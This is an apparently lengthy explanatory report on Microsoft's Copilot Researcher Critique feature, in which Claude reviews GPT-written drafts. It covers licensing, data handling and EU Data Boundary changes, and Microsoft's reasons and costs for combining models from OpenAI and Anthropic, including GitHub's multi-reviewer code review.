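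Suppose GPT's draft contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a careful reader would check half of the claims. On average, that reader would miss 5 false claims. Now suppose Claude's review corrects 4 false claims before the reader sees the report, leaving 6. If the reader still checks half the claims, an average of 3 false ones remain. But if the reader feels reassured by the review and checks only a tenth, an average of 5.4 remain, slightly more than without the review.

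| Share of claims the reader checks | False claims left without a review | False claims left after a review |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 3 |
| A sixth | 8.3 | 5 |
| A tenth | 9 | 5.4 |
| None | 10 | 6 |

In this example, the review does harm only if a reader who would have checked half the claims now checks less than a sixth of them. A reader who was never going to check anything has no vigilance to lose, so the review just removes 4 errors. This is the best reply to the objection, and it probably applies to many users.

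The objection is stronger for readers who decide how much to trust a report by checking a sample of its claims. A reader who checks 10 claims at random has about a one in three chance of finding no errors in the unreviewed draft, and a little over a one in two chance after the review, even though 6 false claims remain. Those may also be harder to spot, because the reviewer will have removed the obvious ones.

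None of the experiments above measured how people respond when they learn that a second model has reviewed a report. A useful study would give the same report to two groups, tell only one of them about the review, and record how many citations each group opened and how many planted errors it found. Until someone does this, the size of the effect is a guess. A company can limit the risk by deciding in advance which claims a person must check, such as any figure that goes into a contract, and having them checked whether or not Claude has reviewed the report.

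## Who can use Critique, and where does their data go?

Critique was still a preview for organisations in early December 2026. According to Microsoft's support page, employees can use it only if they have a paid Copilot licence, their employer is enrolled in the Frontier program, and an administrator allows Anthropic's models. Copilot users can choose models only in the desktop and web apps, according to the same page, so Critique doesn't work on phones.

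The licence is an add-on to an organisation's Microsoft 365 subscription and includes Claude at no extra charge, but Berry (2026) expects Microsoft to start charging partly by use. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* argues that a second supplier and Researcher's dual-model modes add to the company's costs. Microsoft began charging for Cowork partly by use in June.

Organisations on Microsoft's US government clouds can't use Critique even with a licence. Microsoft doesn't offer Anthropic's models there because they lack FedRAMP certification, the US government's security approval for cloud services.

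### Critique has no switch of its own

An administrator can't turn Critique on or off separately. Microsoft explained in its launch notice that Critique and Council become available when an organisation allows Anthropic's models and lets Claude write reports. So in a Frontier organisation, an administrator who allows Claude because staff want Cowork will normally give them Critique too.

Blocking Claude to avoid Critique can disable other features too. Berry found that, as of June, Cowork and the AI features in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, didn't work in organisations that had disabled Anthropic's models.

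The closest thing to a switch for Critique is the setting that controls who can use Claude. An administrator can choose all users, no users, or specific users and groups. Choosing specific users or groups lets an organisation try Critique with a small team, but the setting applies to everything those people do with Claude in Copilot.

### From automatic to optional

At launch, many users didn't have to choose Critique. According to Microsoft's original notice of 30 March, which Microsoft later revised, Critique ran whenever the user left Researcher's model menu on "Auto", the default. Outside Europe, Microsoft had already turned Claude on for most business customers in January. An employee of a Frontier organisation could therefore type a question as usual, and Researcher would send GPT's draft to Claude.

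Microsoft nevertheless told administrators that users' existing workflows wouldn't change "unless the feature is enabled", and that they didn't need to do anything if they didn't plan to enable it. This was misleading for organisations that already allowed Claude, because they had to act to keep Critique off. Microsoft also listed no compliance considerations for the feature, although Critique sends drafts based on work files to another company.

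On 29 April, Microsoft revised the notice to state that Critique runs when the user selects "Critique" in the menu. Microsoft gave no reason. The change gives users more control over what goes to Anthropic, but probably means that Claude reviews fewer reports, since many people never change a default.

Some other descriptions still didn't match the revised notice. In June, Berry still called Critique Researcher's default. In August, Microsoft's support page about choosing models still said that "Auto" should already be selected and would run Critique. Microsoft's separate Critique page says to pick it from the menu, which matches the revised notice, so the product more likely works this way now. A user can check by opening the menu.

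### When will Critique leave preview?

Microsoft first planned to make Critique generally available in July 2026, according to the April version of its roadmap. It did not do so in July, and on 4 August it changed the date to December. As of November, the planned date was still December.

A release did not look imminent in early December. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, published on 2 December, lists ten changes for administrators to prepare for, and Critique isn't among them. The list is a selection, so Microsoft could still meet its December date, but it missed July and could miss this date too.

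General release should remove the need to join Frontier. Organisations would presumably still need Copilot licences and permission to use Claude, because Critique can't run without it.

### What reaches Anthropic, and on what terms?

A draft that GPT writes from an employee's emails and files can contain names, figures and quotations from them. Critique sends the draft to Claude before the employee sees it, so nobody can remove confidential passages first. Claude may also receive the underlying documents, so a cautious administrator should assume that anything Researcher can open for a user could reach Anthropic.

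Anthropic handles this data as a subprocessor, an outside company that processes customer data for Microsoft. In its overview of AI subprocessors, Microsoft gives Researcher's second-model review as an example of how it uses them. Subprocessors may use the data only to provide the service Microsoft hired them to provide.

Microsoft's usual Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum, the part of the contract that governs personal data, therefore extend to Claude. So does its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims over AI output. Lamanna (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, adds in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that customer data isn't used to train foundation models.

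These commitments govern what Anthropic may do with the text, but the text still leaves Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Berry explains that OpenAI's models in Copilot run in Azure, whereas data for Claude goes to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States. If a user chooses Critique instead of GPT alone, Anthropic therefore also handles the report, usually in Amazon's or Google's data centres.

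The terms were weaker in 2025, when Claude first became available in Researcher. Administrators who wanted it had to accept Anthropic's own commercial terms and data processing agreement. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) criticised the lack of auditing detail when Researcher used Claude and described the feature as rushed. Anthropic became a subprocessor on 7 January 2026, almost three months before Critique launched. Microsoft shut down the older arrangement completely on 1 May.

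#### Models that keep data

Some of Anthropic's most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have different terms. Anthropic stores data from these models, and Microsoft's customer agreement doesn't cover that data. *Copilot*, a summary of Microsoft's documentation by the Swiss IT company Cyberdine Systems, lists the storage limits as 30 days for ordinary inputs and outputs, two years for content that Anthropic's misuse checks flag, and seven years for the scores from those checks.

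Microsoft leaves these models, which keep data, off everywhere unless an administrator separately allows them. Critique probably doesn't use them, since Berry reports that Researcher runs on Claude's Opus models. But Microsoft doesn't name Critique's exact models, so an administrator who allows them should ask whether Researcher can use them.

### Europe's rules changed during 2026

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the European Union and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose members are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. In early 2026, Microsoft's page on Anthropic as a subprocessor listed Claude as excluded from the boundary. Microsoft therefore left Claude off by default in the EU and EFTA, and also did so in the United Kingdom. An administrator could turn it on, but had to accept that data would be processed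 outside the boundary.

Lamanna announced on 5 November that Claude in Copilot would move inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026. The post described Claude as off by default in the EU and EFTA and mentioned no plan to change that. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) warned that Microsoft would turn Claude on for all users on 9 December unless administrators had chosen otherwise.

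British organisations get the new default but not the new boundary. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that the change covers Researcher and that Anthropic processes the data in the United States. ChangePilot notes that Microsoft hasn't promised to process it in Britain, and advises customers to check the locations in Microsoft's official list of subprocessors.

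| Organisation's location | Default from January 2026 | Default from 9 December 2026 | Where Claude processes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and EFTA | Off | On | Inside the EU Data Boundary, once Microsoft completes the move |
| United Kingdom | Off | On | United States, according to press reports |
| Most other countries | On | On | Mainly the United States |

Under the December change, Microsoft will turn Claude on if nobody has ever made a choice, but leave it off if an administrator has explicitly chosen "No users". It may be hard to tell whether an administrator chose that setting, because Cyberdine Systems described the European default in September as "No users". An administrator can make sure Claude stays off by explicitly choosing "No users", even if Claude already seems to be off.

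Some organisations in the EU, EFTA and UK allowed Claude only in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, an option that Microsoft described as not covering Researcher. Microsoft will retire this option on 9 December and move these organisations to "All users", according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). Some of them never chose even the narrower option, because Microsoft had turned it on by default for organisations that joined after 25 March.

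On 11 November, Constantin found that Microsoft's documentation still described Claude as outside the EU Data Boundary, six days after Lamanna had announced that it would move inside. The description was accurate because the move hadn't happened yet, but an administrator who read only that page could have missed the planned change.

Administrators in the European Economic Area and the UK automatically receive notice when Microsoft updates its list of subprocessors. Administrators elsewhere have to sign up. Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the European Economic Area, so a Swiss organisation may not hear about a new subprocessor unless it signs up.

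### Should a European law firm allow it?

For example, a partner at a law firm in Vienna might want a report on the competition-law risks of a client's planned takeover. The firm belongs to the Frontier program and has never changed the Anthropic setting. Researcher would read the client's emails and the draft contract, along with court decisions and regulators' guidance on the web. With Critique, Claude would then review what GPT wrote about them.

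For most of 2026, this would have sent a client's confidential plans outside the EU Data Boundary. That wouldn't necessarily have been illegal, since Lamanna describes the boundary as going beyond what regulation requires. But the firm might have promised clients that their files would stay in Europe. Berry warned that Anthropic's status as a subprocessor might not be enough for some companies under the EU's data protection law or their own internal rules. He advised customers with doubts to disable Claude until they had answers.

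Moving Claude's processing into the boundary removes the firm's main objection, as erik365.blog says it does for many European organisations. The firm still has to read its agreements with clients to find out whether they accept another company handling their files. Microsoft will turn Claude on by 9 December but has promised only to complete the move by the end of the year, so the firm should confirm that the move is complete before anyone uses Critique on a client's file.

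The firm also can't be sure this effort would help. Critique's small gain in Microsoft's test came from tasks that relied on public sources, not on contracts and emails. The evidence for Critique is therefore strongest for questions that pose the least risk to the firm, such as how courts have interpreted a common merger clause.

A sensible first step would be to allow Claude only for the firm's library staff, using the "Specific users and groups" setting. Ideally, these staff wouldn't have access to client files. Researcher can open only what its user can, so the drafts sent to Claude would then be unlikely to contain client secrets.

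The partner is a harder case because the setting controls who can use Claude but not which files they use it on, so access would extend to every client file the partner can open. The partner could select Critique for published law and GPT alone for confidential work, but the firm would be relying on a busy lawyer to pick the right menu item every time. Until the firm has checked its client agreements and confirmed the move, it would do better to leave the partner out of the group.

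A firm in London has less reason to agree. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* illustrates the problem of processing outside the boundary with a UK legal team using Researcher and Claude, and the December change doesn't solve it for British customers. If the firm's clients object to American processing, its administrator should select "No users" before 9 December. Administrators can turn Claude off later, but by then staff may already have used it on client files.

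### What do individual subscribers get?

People who pay for Microsoft 365 themselves can get Researcher, but almost certainly not Critique. Until August 2026, the consumer Copilot app had a separate feature called Deep Research, which didn't require the most expensive plan. Microsoft's *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app* gave 18 August as the retirement date and directed people to Researcher, which Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers can use.

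In the United States, Premium costs $19.99 a month or $199.99 a year, according to Notebookcheck. The Personal plan costs $9.99 a month and the Family plan $12.99, but neither includes Researcher, which Microsoft advertised for all three plans as recently as May. A Personal subscriber who wants to keep using Researcher has to pay twice as much.

Premium subscribers can still open their old reports in Researcher, while Personal and Family subscribers can find them in their chat history and save them as Word documents.

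Microsoft's guidance for these subscribers doesn't mention Critique. The launch notice limits the feature to organisations in the Frontier program, and the support page says an administrator must allow Claude, but personal subscriptions have no administrator. The notice also requires a "Microsoft 365 Copilot (Premium) license", which is for work accounts and is easy to confuse with Microsoft 365 Premium, a consumer product.

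## Why does Microsoft combine models from rival suppliers?

Microsoft began paying for Claude in 2025 mainly because customers were unhappy with Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint, and Claude was better at that work than OpenAI's models at the time. The executive who proposed the change also thought that building Copilot around one supplier's models was dangerous. These reasons explain why Copilot offers Claude as well as GPT, but they explain Critique less well, because Critique needs both models for every report.

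### From one supplier to several

Copilot at first depended on OpenAI, in which Microsoft had been investing since 2019. The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella* is the main source for how that changed. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining about Copilot's bugs and its weak handling of Excel and PowerPoint tasks. Charles Lamanna, then a rising executive at Microsoft, took a proposal to the chief executive, Satya Nadella.

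In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) retells what followed. Lamanna wanted Microsoft to pay Anthropic for its models. He recalled that this was "heresy" at the time, because Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. Judson Althoff, who ran Microsoft's commercial business, objected to the price. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at math in Excel and made better-looking slides.

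Lamanna also objected to what he called "model monogamy", and thought it would be dangerous for Copilot to be built around one model for too long. Engineers who build a product this way write their instructions to suit that model and add workarounds for its typical mistakes, which makes it harder over time to switch to another.

This account may flatter Lamanna. By October 2026 he ran Office and co-led Copilot, and people inside Microsoft were discussing him as a possible successor to Nadella. But Althoff's objection is easy to believe, given how much Microsoft now pays Anthropic.

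On 24 September 2025, Microsoft announced that Researcher's users could choose Claude instead of OpenAI's model. On 18 November, Microsoft, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a larger agreement. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and keep Claude available across its Copilot products. When Microsoft introduced Critique four months later, Anthropic was already its supplier, its customer and one of its investments.

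Microsoft has kept adding models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol arrived in M365 Copilot in September, according to *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026), which expected Microsoft's own models soon. The same month, Microsoft began offering Grok, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, starting with organisations in the Frontier program, according to *Grok Bot versus Claude* (buckleyPLANET, 2026).

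Offering models from more suppliers gives administrators more to assess, because an organisation that trusts Microsoft still has to decide whether it trusts each supplier. The buckleyPLANET article praises Grok's speed and low prices but also notes that it posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, and that people later used its image tools to make sexualised fakes of real people.

### What Microsoft owns and may use

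When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27% of the new company. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* gave the same figure in April 2026, as did Parekh in October. The share falls whenever OpenAI issues new shares and Microsoft doesn't buy enough of them to maintain its percentage, so it could be lower now.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again on 27 April 2026. According to their joint statement, OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, although Azure remains its primary cloud and normally gets new products first. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with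 Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was partly permitting something that had already begun.

Under the agreement, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft therefore earns something from these payments and from its stake in OpenAI even when a company chooses ChatGPT over Copilot.

The licence also lets Microsoft keep using GPT in Copilot for another six years, even if relations with OpenAI get worse. Microsoft and Anthropic's November 2025 announcement includes no comparable long-term right to Claude. If Critique lost one of its two models, it would more likely be Claude, the reviewer.

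### Choosing, routing and working together

"Multi-model" can describe three quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What happens to a request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The user picks the model | The menu in Word that offers GPT, Claude and Grok |
| Routing | Software picks one model | "Auto" in the Office apps |
| Joint work | Several models work on the same request | Critique and Council |

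Letting users choose a model works well only if they know which one suits the task, and most have no reason to keep track. Routing makes the choice for them, but the software has to predict which model will do well before any model has produced an answer. Having models work together avoids that prediction, but Microsoft has to run at least two, and the second must improve the result enough to justify its cost.

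Descriptions of Copilot often fail to distinguish between these arrangements. The September update mostly let users or software choose between models, but rquickenden writes that Copilot can "blend" the strengths of different models. Microsoft has used "Auto" for both routing and joint work. In the Office apps it means that software picks one model, but in Researcher at Critique's launch it meant that two models worked on the report.

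Evidence that Claude is better than GPT at slides would give Microsoft a good reason to send slides to Claude, but it wouldn't show that Claude should also review the slides GPT makes.

### How GitHub uses several reviewers

Some of the best evidence on combining models comes from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store code and discuss proposed changes. Its version of Copilot can review a change and comment on possible bugs. On 6 November 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that reviews at the "Balanced" level now used "three reviewer models, with another model combining their findings".

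Balanced reviews in GitHub Copilot use three copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as reviewers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra combines their findings, according to 송 (2026), *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, an article on the Korean site Wikitree. Like Critique, these reviews combine the work of more than one model, but both models come from OpenAI.

GitHub's argument for using several reviewers starts from probability. If one reviewer has a probability *p* of finding a bug, and *n* reviewers work independently, the probability that at least one finds it is:

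1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If *p* is 60%, two reviewers would find the bug 84% of the time and three would find it 94%. Real reviewers do worse because their errors overlap. In Song's experiment, one Claude review found 37% of the planted errors. The formula predicts about 60% for two reviews, but two together found only 43%. GitHub also reports that repeating the same reviewer helps less after the third run because each model keeps missing certain kinds of bugs.

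GitHub therefore tested whether models from different suppliers would do better on ReviewBench, a benchmark introduced in October (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026, *ReviewBench*). *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model arrangement caught 61.3% of critical bugs, while a combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2% and so missed about one-eighth fewer.

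Microsoft published no comparison like this for Critique. GitHub fixed the budget, so the mixed team can't have won only because it used more computing. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards mixing, because GitHub designed the benchmark and reported the best arrangement of each kind. Two models can be combined in more ways than one model can be repeated, so the mixed side had more chances to get a lucky high score on those 219 changes.

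#### Combining the findings

Using several reviewers also produces more false alarms. One way to remove them is to publish only the findings that enough reviewers agree on. In 송's example, three reviewers examine a change to the code that temporarily stores a shop's product data. All three notice that an expiry time is in the wrong unit. Two notice that old data remains after someone renames a product. One warns that the program will crash if a product is missing. The first two problems are real, but the crash warning is false.

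If a comment needs only one vote, Copilot publishes all three comments, including the false one. If it needs two, Copilot publishes only the two comments about real bugs. If it needs three, Copilot drops one of those two as well. Two votes is the best threshold here, but another change might have a serious bug that only one reviewer spots, and this threshold would exclude it.

At the Balanced level, another model checks the findings instead of counting votes. It can open files outside the proposed change, and in this example it would find that another file already handles missing products. It could then drop the false warning, however many reviewers had agreed on it. Claude would have the same advantage in Critique if it could open GPT's sources.

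GitHub offers three levels of review, which Pogorelec compares:

| Level | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4, filtered by voting | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3, checked by another model | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | 8 across three models, checked by another model | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Max costs over 40 times as much as Lite and catches 10 percentage points more. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because GitHub tested Max only on reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, and the other two levels on a much larger set that included outside customers. But even this rough comparison shows why GitHub doesn't put eight reviewers on every small change. On 17 November, it added an "Adaptive" setting that gives routine changes a quick review (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026).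 This is close to routing, except that the software sets the amount of reviewing.

GitHub's reviewers also comment on the code rather than edit it, so the programmer can ignore a bad comment. In Critique, Claude's mistakes go straight into the report. GitHub's results are therefore stronger evidence for having a second model look for problems than for letting it rewrite the work.

### Was Claude better at the work?

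Lamanna's demonstrations are good evidence of why Microsoft paid for Claude, but weaker evidence of how much better Claude was, because he was trying to win an argument and could pick the examples. Still, he demonstrated Claude in the same two programs customers were complaining about, and the improvement was apparently clear enough for Nadella to accept a large new cost.

Microsoft's later behaviour supports this explanation. As OpenAI's models caught up during 2026, Lamanna had Copilot rely on them more. Microsoft would have had little reason to make this shift if it had wanted Claude for its own sake. It seems to have treated Claude's advantage as real but temporary.

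Customer reports are mixed. AT&T, the American telecoms company, has about 18,000 Copilot licences and uses Copilot for most of its automation of individual office work. 爱范儿's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026), a Chinese retelling of The Information's article, also reports that employees at the insurer National Life Group tried Copilot in 2023 and found it useless. Copilot had clearly improved when the company tried it again in spring 2026, but most employees stayed with ChatGPT.

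The improvement wasn't all due to Claude. In agent mode, Microsoft's engineers had both suppliers' models spend longer thinking about tasks in Office. Lamanna found that this worked better for almost everything and made it the default in spring 2026. Customer satisfaction then rose noticeably in Microsoft's internal data. GPT may have benefited as much as Claude from the extra time.

Skill at spreadsheets and slides is weak evidence that Claude is better than GPT at reviewing, which is what matters for Critique. GitHub's test is more relevant, but its mixed team of models found bugs in code. Errors in a market report are often harder to define than bugs, because a program either works or doesn't.

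### Does a second supplier reduce dependence?

Microsoft was looking for alternatives to OpenAI before Lamanna's proposal. In 2024 it brought in Mustafa Suleyman from the AI company Inflection and worked with the French developer Mistral, in what Parekh calls its "AI Backup Plan". So Microsoft probably did not turn to Anthropic only because of a few good demonstrations.

A second supplier helps when a model is unavailable. GitHub announced in its 6 November update that Copilot can switch to another eligible model if its preferred one is down. Outages are a realistic concern for Claude, which the buckleyPLANET article describes as strained by demand.

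Critique has the opposite effect, because it needs both GPT and Claude. Suppose each supplier's service works 99% of the time and their failures are independent. Copilot could then answer 99.99% of the requests that either model can handle, but complete only about 98% of Critique reports, unless Researcher delivers the draft without a review when Claude is down.

If Anthropic raised its prices sharply or stopped supplying Microsoft, a user who had chosen Claude in Word could choose GPT instead. But Critique would need a new reviewer, and Microsoft would have to test it again, because Critique's benchmark results came from Claude's reviews. Microsoft could make the switch easier by training its own reviewing model, or by testing GPT or Grok in the role before it needs them.

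So Microsoft's wish for independence explains Copilot's model menu and router much better than it does Critique. Critique may still help Microsoft's engineers avoid "model monogamy" in Lamanna's sense, because they have to build software that can pass work between different companies' models.

### What Microsoft pays, and how it saves

In October 2026, Microsoft was reportedly on course to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for models to power Copilot. According to the same reporting, it can run OpenAI's models for free.

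GPT is "free" to Microsoft only in the sense that Microsoft pays OpenAI no separate fee for each request. Microsoft still pays for the chips, buildings and electricity that every long research report uses. Anthropic's price has to cover its own computing and help fund the development of its next models. Claude therefore costs Microsoft more than GPT does, but the gap is probably smaller than comparing $2 billion with zero suggests.

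Spread evenly over 30 million Copilot users, Anthropic's $2 billion annual bill comes to about $67 per user per year, or $5.60 a month. Few companies would ignore a cost that large for long, since it is nearly a fifth of the usual $30 monthly price of a Copilot licence and a larger share of a discounted one.

#### The model router

Microsoft's main answer is a model router, software that decides which model handles a request. Parekh reports that the router uses a language model Microsoft developed. It sends each request to the least expensive model that should still give a good result, and most people who use Copilot in Office now let it decide. 爱范儿 adds that Copilot's profit margins improved noticeably as a result.

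Microsoft hasn't published how the router estimates quality, but the basic idea is that it needs an estimate of quality, q(m), and cost, c(m), for each model *m*. It then chooses the model with the lowest c(m) among those whose q(m) is at least some minimum, τ.

Suppose the operations manager who was considering electric vans asks Copilot to build a spreadsheet of the fleet's running costs, and Microsoft requires a 90% chance of an acceptable result. These figures are invented:

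| Model | Chance of an acceptable spreadsheet | Cost to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Small Microsoft model | 70% | 1 cent |
| GPT in 2025 | 80% | 5 cents |
| GPT in late 2026 | 92% | 5 cents |
| Claude | 95% | 20 cents |

In 2025, only Claude would have met the minimum, so the router would have chosen it despite the price. Once GPT reached 92%, the router would have chosen GPT for this request and every similar one, even though Claude would still have been the most likely to succeed.

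That is essentially why Copilot was leaning back towards OpenAI by October 2026. Because Microsoft could run OpenAI's models more cheaply than Anthropic's, they only had to become good enough, not better, at tasks that had previously needed Claude.

Customers may not always want this trade. In the example, switching 1,000 spreadsheets from Claude to GPT saves Microsoft $150 and produces about 30 more bad ones. Microsoft saves about $5 for each extra bad spreadsheet, but the customer bears most of the cost, and an employee could easily spend more than $5 worth of time finding and fixing the mistake. Users can choose a model themselves for important work, though they may not know when the router has picked a weaker one.

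#### Why have GPT write the draft?

Critique goes against the router's logic because Microsoft pays for two models when one might be enough. But the division of labour is fairly economical. GPT does the repeated searching and reading, which is the long part of the job, and Claude only needs to read the finished draft and write a revision, unless it also opens the sources. If Microsoft reversed the roles, Anthropic could charge it for all of that research.

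Microsoft hasn't given cost as a reason for having GPT write the drafts, but it would be a sensible one. Cost might also explain why the company has been slow to offer the reverse, with Claude drafting and GPT reviewing.

### Bargaining over price

There is little sign that Microsoft brought in Claude to negotiate lower prices, though a buyer with two suppliers can usually get a better price from each. Microsoft already had OpenAI's models without a separate fee, so a competitor couldn't make them much cheaper, and Althoff opposed the deal because it would raise costs.

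Claude could still have strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position in other negotiations with OpenAI. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share in April 2026, after seven months of offering Claude in Copilot. But Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence in the same agreement, so it may have traded exclusivity for an end to the payments. No published account connects the new terms to Claude.

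Microsoft has more obvious bargaining power over Anthropic. The router lets it move millions of requests to GPT without asking users to change anything, so it can credibly threaten to buy less if Anthropic's price is too high. Neither company has published what Microsoft pays per request, so outsiders can't tell whether this has lowered the price. Bargaining power looks more like a useful result of having two suppliers than a reason for the original decision to use both.

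Critique weakens that advantage slightly. As long as Microsoft advertises a review by Claude, it has to buy that review from Anthropic.

### Could better models sell more Copilot?

Microsoft had a strong reason to spend money on improving Copilot, because most of its customers weren't buying it. In January 2026 the company reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, which GeekWire calculated as about 3.3% of its 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 users. GeekWire described Critique as Microsoft's latest attempt to raise that number.

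Fortune (2026) reported that the proportion was still below 4.5% in May and that sales were slower than Microsoft would like. Microsoft's share price fell 34% between late October 2025 and late March 2026, as many investors came to doubt that businesses would buy AI from traditional software companies.

By October, Copilot had over 30 million corporate users, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The reports don't call these users paid seats, but they probably are, since doubling January's 15 million paid seats gives 30 million. If so, and if there were still 450 million commercial users in total, about 6.7% of them had Copilot.

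| Date in 2026 | Copilot users | Share of 450 million |
|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million paid seats | 3.3% |
| May | Fewer than about 20 million paying | Below 4.5% |
| October | Over 30 million corporate users | Above 6.7% |

On these figures, most of the growth came after May. Claude had been in Copilot since the previous September, so its arrival alone doesn't explain the timing. Agent mode became the default in spring, and Microsoft made Copilot Cowork generally available in June. The growth more likely came from customers responding to what Copilot could now do, which depended partly on Claude but also on better GPT models and Microsoft's own software.

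The payments to Anthropic could make sense even if Claude caused only some of this growth. A Copilot seat brings in $30 a month, or $360 a year, before discounts, so about 5.6 million extra seats would cover a $2 billion bill. Copilot gained at least 15 million. Discounts and Microsoft's other costs would raise the number of seats needed.

Critique can't have contributed much, because it was still limited to the Frontier program in early December and most buyers couldn't use it. It may have helped salespeople show that Copilot could do something ChatGPT and Claude didn't offer on their own, but there is no public evidence that it won customers.

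### Is Microsoft's advantage in the software or the models?

One view is that models are becoming interchangeable, and that Microsoft's strength lies in the data and software around them. Microsoft holds its customers' emails, files and calendars, controls who may see them, and makes the programs their employees already use all day. It can then buy whichever model is best or cheapest in a given month. The router, the addition of Grok and the quick return to OpenAI all support this view.

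Lamanna's forecast supports part of it. In *'Agents are very harsh customers'* (Bishop, 2026), he expects that most business software will eventually be used by AI agents instead of directly by people. That software will have less pricing power, because an agent will use whatever does the job instead of staying with a familiar program. Microsoft's router already chooses language models this way, and Claude lost work to GPT as soon as GPT was good enough.

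But the same could happen to Microsoft. If employees give their instructions to Claude or ChatGPT, and those agents open the Excel files, Excel becomes the software in the background. Lamanna doesn't think this would be all bad. He told GeekWire that agents, because they work nonstop, would bring "a massive surge of demand on the back end", meaning Microsoft 365. Microsoft would need to charge for that use, since an agent working all night doesn't add another monthly subscription.

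The other view is that Microsoft now relies on two suppliers that compete for its customers. Its September 2026 Copilot app added AI coding and always-on agents, and *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI* (Bishop, 2026) presents the app as a direct challenge to both companies. Both can sell to the same businesses without Microsoft, and National Life Group's employees show that some users will prefer a supplier's own product even after Copilot improves.

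The clearest warning for Microsoft came in programming, where its strong position in existing software didn't protect it from a supplier that built a better way to work. Microsoft makes some of the most widely used programs for writing code and owns GitHub, so it had both the customers and the surrounding software. Microsoft still didn't anticipate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* (Constantin, 2026) reports Nadella's view that the traditional program in which developers write code faded within six months of Claude Code.

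Microsoft's surrounding software isn't always good either, and a better model can't make up for Copilot failing to find the right email. In an email to engineers about the consumer version of Copilot, Nadella complained that its connections to Gmail and Microsoft's own Outlook "for [the] most part don't really work", according to The Information.

Microsoft is trying to reduce its reliance on both suppliers by developing its own models. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman told employees about changes to the company's Copilot organisation and its "superintelligence effort". Microsoft's models may soon take over much of the simple work, since the router can use any model that gives an adequate result. For harder tasks, the company will probably depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for longer, and customers have the most reason to pay extra for these tasks.

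OpenAI is unlikely to sell a research agent that has Claude correct GPT, and Anthropic has little reason to sell one in which GPT does the research. Microsoft and other companies can combine the two models, as OpenRouter already does, but Microsoft can also give them access to a customer's work files under existing permissions. Microsoft's advantage with Critique therefore depends mostly on those files, but its published tests of Critique used only public sources.
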